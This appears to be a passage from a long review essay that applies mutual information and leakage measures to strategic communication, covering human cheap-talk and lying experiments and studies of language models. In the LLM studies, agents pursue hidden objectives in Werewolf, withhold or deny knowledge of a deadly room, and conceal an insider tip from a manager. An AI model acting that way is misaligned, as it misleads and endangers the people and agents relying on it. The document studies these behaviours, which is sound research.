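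Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the error from a classical result about entropy. With K categories and N independent observations, the plug-in entropy is too low by about (K − 1)/(2N) in natural units, or nats, each worth 1/ln 2 = 1.44 bits. Mutual information is H(r) + H(a) − H(r,a). For K preferences and M actions, the joint entropy has KM categories and therefore the largest shortfall, and subtracting it leaves a surplus:

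$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{(KM-1)-(K-1)-(M-1)}{2N\ln 2} = \frac{(K-1)(M-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

The next table applies this to ten preference bins and two fruits. If the true mutual information is zero, the estimate exceeds the value in the last column about 5% of the time. Those values come from Wilks' theorem, which gives the estimate's approximate distribution in that case.

| Customers observed | Average excess | Value that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
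|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.130 bits | 0.244 bits |
| 200 | 0.032 bits | 0.061 bits |
| 500 | 0.013 bits | 0.024 bits |

With 50 customers, chance alone can produce an estimate as large as the 0.23 bits that a naive buyer actually transmits when the apple is 1 step away. The formula is only approximate for so few customers. If each bin holds exactly five customers and each chooses by tossing a coin, the exact average estimate is 0.153 bits.

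Unequal sample sizes can make an agent look deceptive. Suppose an investigator compares 50 choices that buyers made in private with 500 that they made while a seller watched. Even if the buyers behaved identically in both conditions, the estimate from the private choices would be about 0.12 bits higher on average, so mutual information would appear to fall when the seller was watching.

The simplest remedy is to subtract the expected bias. In Bâ's main example, drivers fall into three age classes and their insurance claims into four levels of severity. The true mutual information is 0.014 bits, but with 100 drivers the plug-in estimate is too high by about 0.043 bits. Simulations with 500 samples of each size show that the corrected estimates centre on the true value, and that the correction stops mattering at about 500 drivers. The correction subtracts the same amount from every estimate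 at a given sample size, so it doesn't make them less noisy. It also cannot change the result of a significance test, because the paper's own derivation shows that the threshold moves by exactly as much as the estimate. Bâ's warning that uncorrected estimates cause too many false alarms therefore applies only to people who treat any value above zero as evidence of a connection.

The correction also needs a reasonable number of observations per cell. With 100 preference bins, two fruits and 50 customers, it would subtract 1.43 bits from an estimate that can't exceed 1 bit. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports the same problem in neural networks. Where data were plentiful, the correction averaged 0.114 bits, less than the variation between training runs. Where data were sparse, it averaged 3.739 bits and pushed some estimates as low as −3.169. Mutual information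 can't be negative, so users can at least tell that these estimates are wrong. Several more sophisticated corrections in the study also failed on sparse data, but without any such sign.

The formula assumes that both actions have some chance of occurring, so it doesn't apply to a buyer who pools completely. If she always takes the apple, the plug-in estimate is exactly zero at any sample size, and correcting it would make it wrong.

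### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test does not rely on formulas for large samples. The observer calculates the mutual information for his real data. He then shuffles the preferences among the customers, which breaks any link with their actions but keeps the total for each preference and each fruit, and calculates it again. After many shuffles, he checks how often the shuffled data gave a value at least as high as the real one. The test in *fastMI* (2022) works this way, and rejects independence at the 5% level if the real value is above the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones.

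Suppose four customers prefer apples and four prefer oranges. If each takes her favourite, the estimated mutual information is 1 bit. There are 70 ways to choose which four customers took apples, and two of them, the real one and its exact inversion, give 1 bit, so chance would produce this estimate about 3% of the time. If one of the apple lovers takes an orange instead, the estimate is still 0.55 bits, but 8 of the 56 possible arrangements give that value, so chance would produce it 14% of the time.

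When the context varies, the observer should shuffle only among customers who faced the same context. *Bayesian Network Structure Learning with Permutation Tests* (2011) describes this procedure for any set of conditioning variables. In the shop, he would shuffle separately for each distance, so that he doesn't mistake a link between where apple lovers live and which fruit is near for a link between taste and choice. He should also keep each regular customer's choices together as he shuffles, because fifty choices by five people are not fifty independent observations. Bâ's formulas don't cover repeated choices by the same person either.

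The choice of test matters most when tables are sparse. The simulations in *Exact Comparison of Explanatory Strength of Two Dependent Predictors* (2026) address a slightly different problem, which of two predictors carries more information about an outcome. A shopkeeper would face it if he wanted to know whether the walk or the purchase carries more information about taste. A permutation test remained reliable, but a standard test based on large-sample theory gave false alarms 10–18% of the time with 100 observations or fewer. Bootstrapping, which resamples the data with replacement, tended to lose rare categories, so its false alarm rate fell as low as 1.4% with 20 observations, but it also missed real differences.

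These tests can show that some information is present, but a non-significant result with 50 customers doesn't show that buyers reveal little, let alone that they are hiding anything.

### A ceiling on what samples can prove

Counting becomes impossible when actions are long texts or paths through a building, because almost every one occurs only once. Researchers then often train a neural network to find a lower bound on the mutual information. One such bound, due to Donsker and Varadhan, uses a function f that scores how well a preference and an action fit together:

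$$I(r;a) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p(r,a)}\big[f(r,a)\big] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{p(r)p(a)}\big[e^{f(r,a)}\big]$$

The first average is over real pairs, and the second is over pairs in which the preference and the action come from different agents. The result is in nats. Training adjusts f to maximize the right-hand side, in the hope that it comes close to the true value.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows why large estimates are unreliable. If actions identify preferences very precisely, mismatched pairs that happen to fit well are extremely rare, but e^f is so large for them that they can dominate the second average. An event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of never appearing in N samples. A reliable lower bound has to allow for rare pairs that the sample missed, so it can't exceed about ln N.

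They then prove that the obstacle isn't specific to this formula. Take any method that promises, for every possible distribution, a lower bound that is correct at least 99% of the time. Given N ≥ 50 samples, it will with a probability of at least 96% report no more than

$$2\ln N + 5 \ \text{nats}$$

The proof relies on the fact that mutual information can't exceed entropy. If none of the rarer values in a sample appears twice, the sample looks the same whether the values come from an enormous range or from one with only a few times N² members. A method that must be right in both cases can't report a number higher than the entropy possible in the smaller range.

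The ceiling is about 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million. Certifying 100 bits would take roughly 90 trillion samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information. McAllester and Stratos also found a mistake in the published proof that this number grows much more slowly for MINE, a popular neural estimator that uses the Donsker-Varadhan bound.

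None of this is an obstacle for the fruit shop. One choice between two fruits carries at most 1 bit, and no number of choices can reveal more about a preference than the preference's entropy, which is 3.32 bits for ten equally likely values. The ceiling starts to matter when the hidden preference is complicated, such as a separate like or dislike for each of several hundred products.

The theorem also applies only to methods that assume nothing about the distribution. An experimenter who assigns the preferences knows their entropy, H(r), exactly. She can train a program on half of the data to predict r from a, measure its average log loss on the other half, and subtract that loss from H(r). This estimates the gain G for the program's predictions. G can't exceed the mutual information, so apart from sampling error the estimate won't be too high. The estimate is lower if the program overfits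 or is too simple to decode the behaviour, whereas overfitting a table of counts makes the plug-in estimate too high.

When the entropy of r is also unknown, McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating both H(r) and H(r|a) in this way and taking the difference. Each estimate tends to be too high, so the difference could be too high or too low, and McAllester and Stratos offer no guarantee. In their experiments with artificial data, this method still did better than the existing lower bounds.

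### One bit can be worth very different amounts

Even an exact value of mutual information can be a poor measure of the risk to someone with a secret. Suppose a buyer has one of 1,024 equally likely preferences, or 10 bits of uncertainty. One policy reveals the preference completely one time in ten and otherwise reveals nothing. Another always reveals one binary digit of it. Both reveal 1 bit on average, but an observer with one guess is right about 10% of the time under the first policy and 0.2% under the second.

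*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) makes this argument about computer programs that leak secrets such as passwords. One example compares two programs that each hold a 16-bit secret. The first prints the secret in full if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the secret's last three binary digits. The second looks worse by mutual information, at 3 bits compared with 2.17 for the first. But an attacker who sees the output can guess the first program's secret one time in eight, and the second's only one time in 8,192.

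Smith therefore starts from the attacker's chance of success. The vulnerability V of a secret is the probability that the best single guess is right. Before any observation, it is the largest prior probability. Afterwards, it is the average of the largest posterior probabilities:

$$V(r) = \max_r p(r), \qquad V(r|a) = \sum_a p(a)\,\max_r p(r|a)$$

The min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the ratio between them:

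$$L_\infty = \log_2 \frac{V(r|a)}{V(r)}$$

The leakage is 6.69 bits for the buyer who occasionally reveals everything and 1 bit for the one who always reveals a digit. Min-entropy leakage can also rank ordinary policies in the opposite order from mutual information. It is 0.58 bits for the half-pooling buyer and 0.68 bits for the one who follows her taste 80% of the time, although the half-pooling buyer has the higher mutual information.

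Min-entropy leakage can also miss information that a buyer's choices reveal. When nine buyers in ten prefer apples, the mostly honest policy still transmits 0.211 bits, but its min-entropy leakage is zero. Even after seeing a buyer choose an orange, the seller should think it equally likely that the buyer prefers apples or oranges. He therefore can't do better than always guessing apples, which is right 90% of the time whether or not he watches.

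Smith acknowledges a related difficulty. A program that always prints all but the last three bits of a secret has almost the same leakage as one that prints the whole secret an eighth of the time. The first is worse if the attacker has eight guesses, because he is certain to succeed. The second may be worse if one wrong guess sets off an alarm, because he can wait until the program prints the secret.

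The appropriate measure thus depends on what the observer can do with the information. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that averaging suits an engineer who will use a channel many times, but not someone worried about an adversary who sees a single output. It describes a more general measure, g-leakage, in which the observer receives a payoff that depends on both his guess and the truth. For any payoff between 0 and 1, the largest g-leakage over all priors provably can't exceed the largest min-entropy leakage. Seeing which of two fruits a buyer takes can therefore at most double the seller's expected payoff, whatever the seller's goal.

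In the shop, the natural payoff is the price the seller gets. With naive buyers who make no errors, a seller who sees nothing earns 5 per customer. When both fruits are 5 steps away, the buyer's choice gives him 1 bit of information and he earns 5.63. When the apple is 1 step away, the choice gives him only 0.47 bits, but he still earns 5.41. Most of that gain comes from the one customer in ten who walks 9 steps to the orange and then pays 9 for another.

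## Do people and language models behave as the theory predicts?

Nobody appears to have published a test of the fruit-shop game with human buyers and sellers. In the closest experiments with people, the sender's private information is a fact instead of a preference. The receiver knows what the sender wants, but not what the sender has seen. The experimenter assigns the fact at random and records what the sender says about it, so anyone with the data could calculate the mutual information between the fact and the sender's statement.

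### People reveal more than they should

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's prediction that less information survives as the two sides' interests move apart. In each round, a student at a computer saw a number s, which was equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and sent a message naming one of those numbers. The sender could also list several and let the computer pick one. Another student read the message and chose an action a from 1 to 9. Their payoffs in points were

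$$U_R = 110 - 10\,|s-a|^{1.4}, \qquad U_S = 110 - 10\,|s+d-a|^{1.4}$$

The receiver wanted the action to equal s, the sender wanted it to equal s + d, and both knew this. No two students met more than once. The last two columns of the table compare the receivers' earnings with the 71.59 points that a receiver would average by always choosing 5.

| d | Information in the most informative equilibrium | Correlation of number and message, predicted | Observed | Receivers' average payoff | Gain over ignoring messages |
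|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.32 bits | 1.000 | 0.916 | 101.79 | +30.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.97 bits | 0.750 | 0.896 | 93.54 | +21.95 |
| 2 | 0.72 bits | 0.500 | 0.734 | 83.69 | +12.10 |
| 4 | 0 bits | 0.000 | 0.391 | 65.84 | −5.75 |

The messages became less informative as d grew, as the theory predicts. But at every d except 0.5, they followed the true number more closely than the theory allows, and receivers' actions followed the messages more closely too. Cai and Wang call this overcommunication.

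They measured information by correlation, which may overstate the effect at d = 1.2 and d = 2. At d = 1.2, an equilibrium sender reveals only whether the number is above 3. The predicted correlation of 0.750 assumes that the sender then names a number at random from the right group. If senders always said "3" for the low group and "7" for the high one, they would reveal the same amount, but the correlation would be 0.866, close to the observed 0.896. At d = 2, the same change raises the prediction from 0.500 to 0.707, and the observed correlation is 0.734. Mutual information doesn't depend on which words the senders choose, so calculating it from a table of numbers against messages would show whether they revealed more than predicted. With only 70 rounds at d = 1.2, though, the plug-in estimate would be about 0.16 bits too high.

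The evidence is much better at d = 4, where there were 580 rounds and the theory predicts no information at all. When the message was "5", the true number was 1 in 43.75% of cases, 3 in 16.25%, 5 in 28.75%, 7 in 6.25% and 9 in 5%. A receiver who knew these frequencies would have learned

$$\log_2 5 - H(0.4375,\ 0.1625,\ 0.2875,\ 0.0625,\ 0.05) = 2.32 - 1.93 = 0.39 \text{ bits}$$

from the message. The percentages fit a sample of 80 messages, for which chance would account for only about 0.04 bits.

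Many senders who saw a 1 seem to have asked for the action they wanted, 5 (1 + 4), while others who saw a 5 reported it truthfully. Exaggerating like this reveals a lot about the number the sender saw. A sender who always added 4, up to a maximum of 9, would transmit 1.37 bits.

The receivers made poor use of the information in the messages. The best reply to a "5" was 3, which would have earned them about 80 points on average, compared with about 70 for taking the message at face value. Over all messages at d = 4, they did worse than if they had ignored the senders, and the senders earned 7.43 points more than in equilibrium. As with the seller whose log-score gain was negative, the messages were informative but listening to them left the receivers worse off.

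Cai and Wang offer two explanations, and both fit the data fairly well. The first sorts players into levels, similar to the theory-of-mind levels in the fruit shop. Senders at the lowest level tell the truth, and receivers at that level believe them. Senders one level up ask for the action they want, and receivers one level up subtract d from whatever they hear. About 75% of the students fitted one of these types. The second explanation assumes that everyone has correct beliefs about the other players but makes noisy choices, much as the buyer does under the softmax rule.

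Overcommunication persisted with practice, at least over 31 rounds. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese participants. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* describes the same pattern across 25 years of experiments. Messages carry less information as interests diverge, but senders exaggerate naively by adding an amount to the truth, so receivers could infer more than the equilibrium predicts.

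### Fitting a lie to its audience

Cai and Wang's senders could lie without being punished. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022) added the risk of punishment in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*. Their sender sees the true state k and reports a state k\*, and the receiver either accepts the report or challenges it. A higher report earns the sender more if the receiver accepts it, but is less plausible. The receiver wants to catch lies without making false accusations.

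In Oey and colleagues' model, the sender picks a report by predicting which reports the receiver will challenge, and the receiver decides what to challenge by predicting how the sender lies. Each player spreads their belief over several levels of reasoning that the other might use, which avoids the endless cycling that adversarial reasoning can produce. Alon and colleagues instead assume that the other player reasons exactly one level below.

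They compare this with simpler accounts of lying. People might dislike big lies and so add only a little to the truth, whatever the receiver believes. Or they might think that receivers challenge at random, in which case they should always tell the biggest lie available. The experiments favoured the model in which people reason about each other. Senders adjusted the size of their lies to what was plausible, and fitted them to the receiver's beliefs even when they knew those beliefs were wrong.

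The model predicts the rate and content of lies rather than mutual information, but one could calculate it from the public data, which record both the true state and the report. This would help to separate the simpler accounts, because someone who adds a small fixed amount to the truth reveals nearly everything to a receiver who knows the habit, while someone who always claims the maximum reveals nothing. For the experiment with mistaken audiences, it would be more useful to score the receiver's beliefs against the truth.

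### Ten seconds with a seller

People can also reveal private information through their manner. *How private is private information?* (Belot and van de Ven, 2016) reverses the roles of the fruit shop, so the seller has the secret. The seller draws a red or a black card, each equally likely, and has ten seconds face to face with the buyer to recommend a colour. The seller earns €20 if the buyer picks red, and the buyer earns €20 for picking the card's colour. In every equilibrium, the recommendation is uninformative.

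The 310 participants, most of whom were strangers to each other, came close to that. Sellers with a red card recommended red almost every time, and sellers with a black card admitted it only 11% of the time. If we assume that sellers with a red card always recommended red, the recommendation carries 0.057 bits of information about the card.

Belot and van de Ven measured lie detection by the difference between two purchase rates. Buyers chose red 61% of the time when the card was red and 46% when it was black, a gap of 15 percentage points. They were therefore right about 57.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% if they had followed every recommendation. The buyer's choice carries 0.016 bits of information about the card. The gap seems more impressive from the seller's side, since a seller with a red card could expect to earn about a third more than one with a black card.

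Part of the gap comes from the few sellers who admitted to a black card. Among those who recommended red, the figures were 62% and 50%, so the purchase still carries about 0.01 bits of information. The buyers could only have got this from the sellers' words and manner, which must have carried at least as much, by the data processing inequality. They may have carried much more that the buyers missed. Belot and van de Ven cite another experiment in which senders' pupils widened more when they deceived more. A receiver who could measure this could have raised her payoff by 16–21%.

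Giving buyers another 90 seconds to question the seller didn't clearly help them. Their confidence was more informative, with a 19-point gap in purchases among the quarter of choices they were surest about.

None of these experiments measures how well people hide what they want. To measure this, an experimenter could pay each buyer a randomly assigned amount for apples and oranges and tell sellers the range of amounts. Sellers would set their prices after seeing the buyer's walk. The experimenter could then calculate the mutual information directly from the records. Having sellers set prices before the walk in half of the rounds would show how much of the hiding was strategic.

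### Secret objectives in Werewolf

Language models are easier to test this way, because an experimenter can assign an objective in the prompt. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) did so in Werewolf, a party game in which two hidden werewolves try to outnumber six villagers. At night, the werewolves choose a victim, one villager (the Seer) learns another player's role, and another villager (the Doctor) protects someone. By day, the players talk and then vote in secret on whom to expel.

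In each game, one of the eight players could have a different objective from the usual one for its role. A "benevolent" player's objective was for its own team to win, an "individualistic" player's was only to survive, and a "malevolent" player's was for its own team to lose. The researchers tested four models and ran 30 games for each combination of objective, role and model.

The objectives affected who won, and a malevolent Seer lowered the villagers' win rate by as much as 57 percentage points. But the other players hardly noticed. When the researchers asked them twice a day whether anyone was secretly pursuing a different objective, they answered "none" more than 90% of the time, and a misaligned player received votes in much the same pattern as a benevolent one.

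Fauchard and colleagues looked for traces of the objective by converting the players' private reasoning and public remarks into numerical vectors and clustering them. The reasoning mostly separated by objective, while the public remarks overlapped. They didn't compute mutual information, but their design is unusually well suited to it because the objective varies and the researchers know it. Three equally likely objectives have an entropy of 1.58 bits.

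The Doctor can protect itself at night without anyone else knowing. The last column gives a rough estimate, based on the published rates, of how much one such decision reveals about the objective.

| Model | Protects itself if benevolent | If individualistic | If malevolent | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 70.3% | 59.7% | 0.177 bits |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 5.7% | 38.0% | 17.1% | 0.083 bits |
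| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.6% | 33.3% | 21.0% | 0.027 bits |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.1% | 23.7% | 16.2% | 0.019 bits |

The researchers counted public remarks in which the Doctor revealed its role or said whom it had protected. Averaged over the models, these made up 44% of a benevolent Doctor's remarks, 34% of an individualistic one's and 42% of a malevolent one's. Knowing whether a remark was of this kind gives only 0.006 bits of information about the Doctor's objective. The self-protection rates, averaged in the same way, give 0.061 bits, about ten times as much.

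This seems to meet Young's criterion for deception, under which behaviour reveals much less about the agent's goal when others are watching, but the comparison isn't quite fair. A yes-or-no count omits most of what a remark contains, a Doctor makes many remarks in a game, and Fauchard and colleagues trust their phrase counts only for the direction of a change. Overlapping clusters don't show that the text is uninformative, since a program trained to predict the objective might succeed where unsupervised sorting failed. The program's average log loss on new games would give a lower bound on how much information the talk contains about the objective.

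Talking and protecting are also different activities, so one might reveal more about the objective than the other even without an audience. Making the votes public in half of the games would be a cleaner test. If public votes revealed less than private ones, the audience would be the likely reason.

### Warnings that nobody trusted

Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, used a game whose prompt didn't tell any model to deceive. Four AI agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food. An agent alone in one of these gets 2 points, two agents who share get 1 point each, and three or more get nothing. Any agent who enters the fourth room, the "death room", loses a point. Only one agent knows which room that is, and in the standard version the others don't know that anyone has been told.

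The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 runs. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. More capable models were no more honest than less capable ones from the same developer. A panel of three other models labelled the messages, and fixed rules then sorted each run into a category. Three human annotators checked 24 of the runs and agreed with the category 85% of the time on average.

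The 73% depends on a broad definition of deception, which includes withholding information that the others need. In most deceptive runs, the informed agent either proposed the death room to another agent, or kept quiet about or endorsed a plan that would send another agent there. It made a false statement about a room's safety or its own knowledge, without also being honest, in only one run. Staying silent worked well because the agents tended to spread out. At least one of the three uninformed agents entered the death room in 94% of runs, compared with the 58% expected if they had picked rooms at random.

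The secret in this game is which room is the death room, worth 2 bits, rather than the agent's preference. Casey and colleagues didn't calculate how much the messages revealed about it, but the amount could be surprisingly high. Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs. If each agent offered a companion one room, choosing the death room 90% of the time and otherwise any of the other three, the offer would carry 1.37 bits to a listener who knew the habit. As with the buyer who takes the wrong fruit nine times in ten, the offer would endanger only a listener who trusted it.

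Honest agents often failed to convince the others. In the 79 honest runs, about half of the 237 uninformed agents questioned the informed agent's warning. Of those who questioned it, 44% entered the death room, compared with 21% of the rest. An agent choosing at random would have entered it 25% of the time. In 81% of the runs where the informed agent named the death room outright, at least one other agent still entered it.

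Casey and colleagues measured skepticism by what agents said, such as requests for a reason to believe the warning. Alon and colleagues would measure how far the warning moved each agent's belief, which an experimenter could do by asking the agent for the probability of each room before and after the warning. A convinced agent's belief would move by 2 bits, and the belief of an agent who ignored the warning would move by zero. This would distinguish agents who only asked questions from those who rejected the warning.

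The uninformed agents had no reason to think that anyone could know which room was the death room, so their doubts were more reasonable than the results suggest. In another version of the game, all the agents were told that one of them knew, but not which one. The share of honest runs in which someone entered the death room fell from 88% to 0.4% (one run in 229). The agents took a warning more seriously once they learned that it could be based on knowledge, whereas the seller in the fruit shop becomes more suspicious of the buyer after learning more about her situation.

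The same information also changed the informed agents' behavior. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, for example from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. But the number of runs with an outright falsehood rose from one to 42 (28 of them by Grok 4.6). In nearly all of these runs, the agent denied knowing anything when asked. Staying silent had become harder, so agents either told the truth or lied. Telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal had much less effect. Only Claude Opus 5 changed substantially, with deception falling from 100% to 76%.

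The researchers also made an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, more honest in two ways. Adjusting its internal activations towards honesty lowered its deception rate from 86% to zero at the strongest setting, and training lowered it to 6%. The trained model gave short warnings, which 37% of the other agents questioned, while only 4% questioned the adjusted model's longer warnings. At least one agent entered the death room in 22% of runs with the trained model and in none with the adjusted one. Two senders can therefore be almost equally honest and still leave their receivers with different beliefs.

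### Whose objective is it?

Both the Werewolf players and the *Four Bridges* agents received their objectives from prompts. The *Four Bridges* prompt told the agents to maximise their score and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret. Shkolnikov argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) that such experiments can show that a model deceives in pursuit of an objective, but not that the objective is the model's own. Similarly, someone who reads out a misleading script may deceive a listener even though somebody else devised the deception.

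He tested this on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, using a story about a trading program that profits from an inside tip and must then report to its manager. He measured the probability that each model gave to concealing the tip, instead of counting its answers. When the manager didn't already know about the tip, the probability of concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen than when the manager did. The models' answers therefore depended on whether the manager could still be misled, although the size of the effect varied a great deal with the wording of the question.

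Giving the program the objective of maximising returns also made concealment more likely, even when concealment would forfeit the gains. This suggests that the models were not simply pursuing the stated objective, but the result is tentative because Shkolnikov's checks suggested that they didn't represent the payoffs reliably. In another comparison, he gave the models an objective and a reason to conceal the tip, with or without the tactic spelled out. Spelling it out raised the probability of concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Even when the prompt supplied no tactic, the models could have learned one in training, so the experiment can't show where the tactic came from.

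Mutual information also can't show whether the model had adopted the objective as its own or was only playing a part. The bits calculated for the Werewolf Doctor measure how much its decisions reveal about its instructions, and they would be the same in either case.

Asking a model afterwards what it wanted doesn't solve the problem, because it may have had no preference to report. Shkolnikov told models to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run contained its own choice. When he later asked what the choice had been, the answers were spread over all ten options. When he instead put a secret choice into the text beforehand, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9%. A researcher who used the answers from the first version as the hidden variable would be measuring information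 about a choice the model had not yet made.

Some detectors read a model's internal activations instead of its behaviour. Shkolnikov thinks this kind of evidence could distinguish what the model already represented from an answer it made up when asked.
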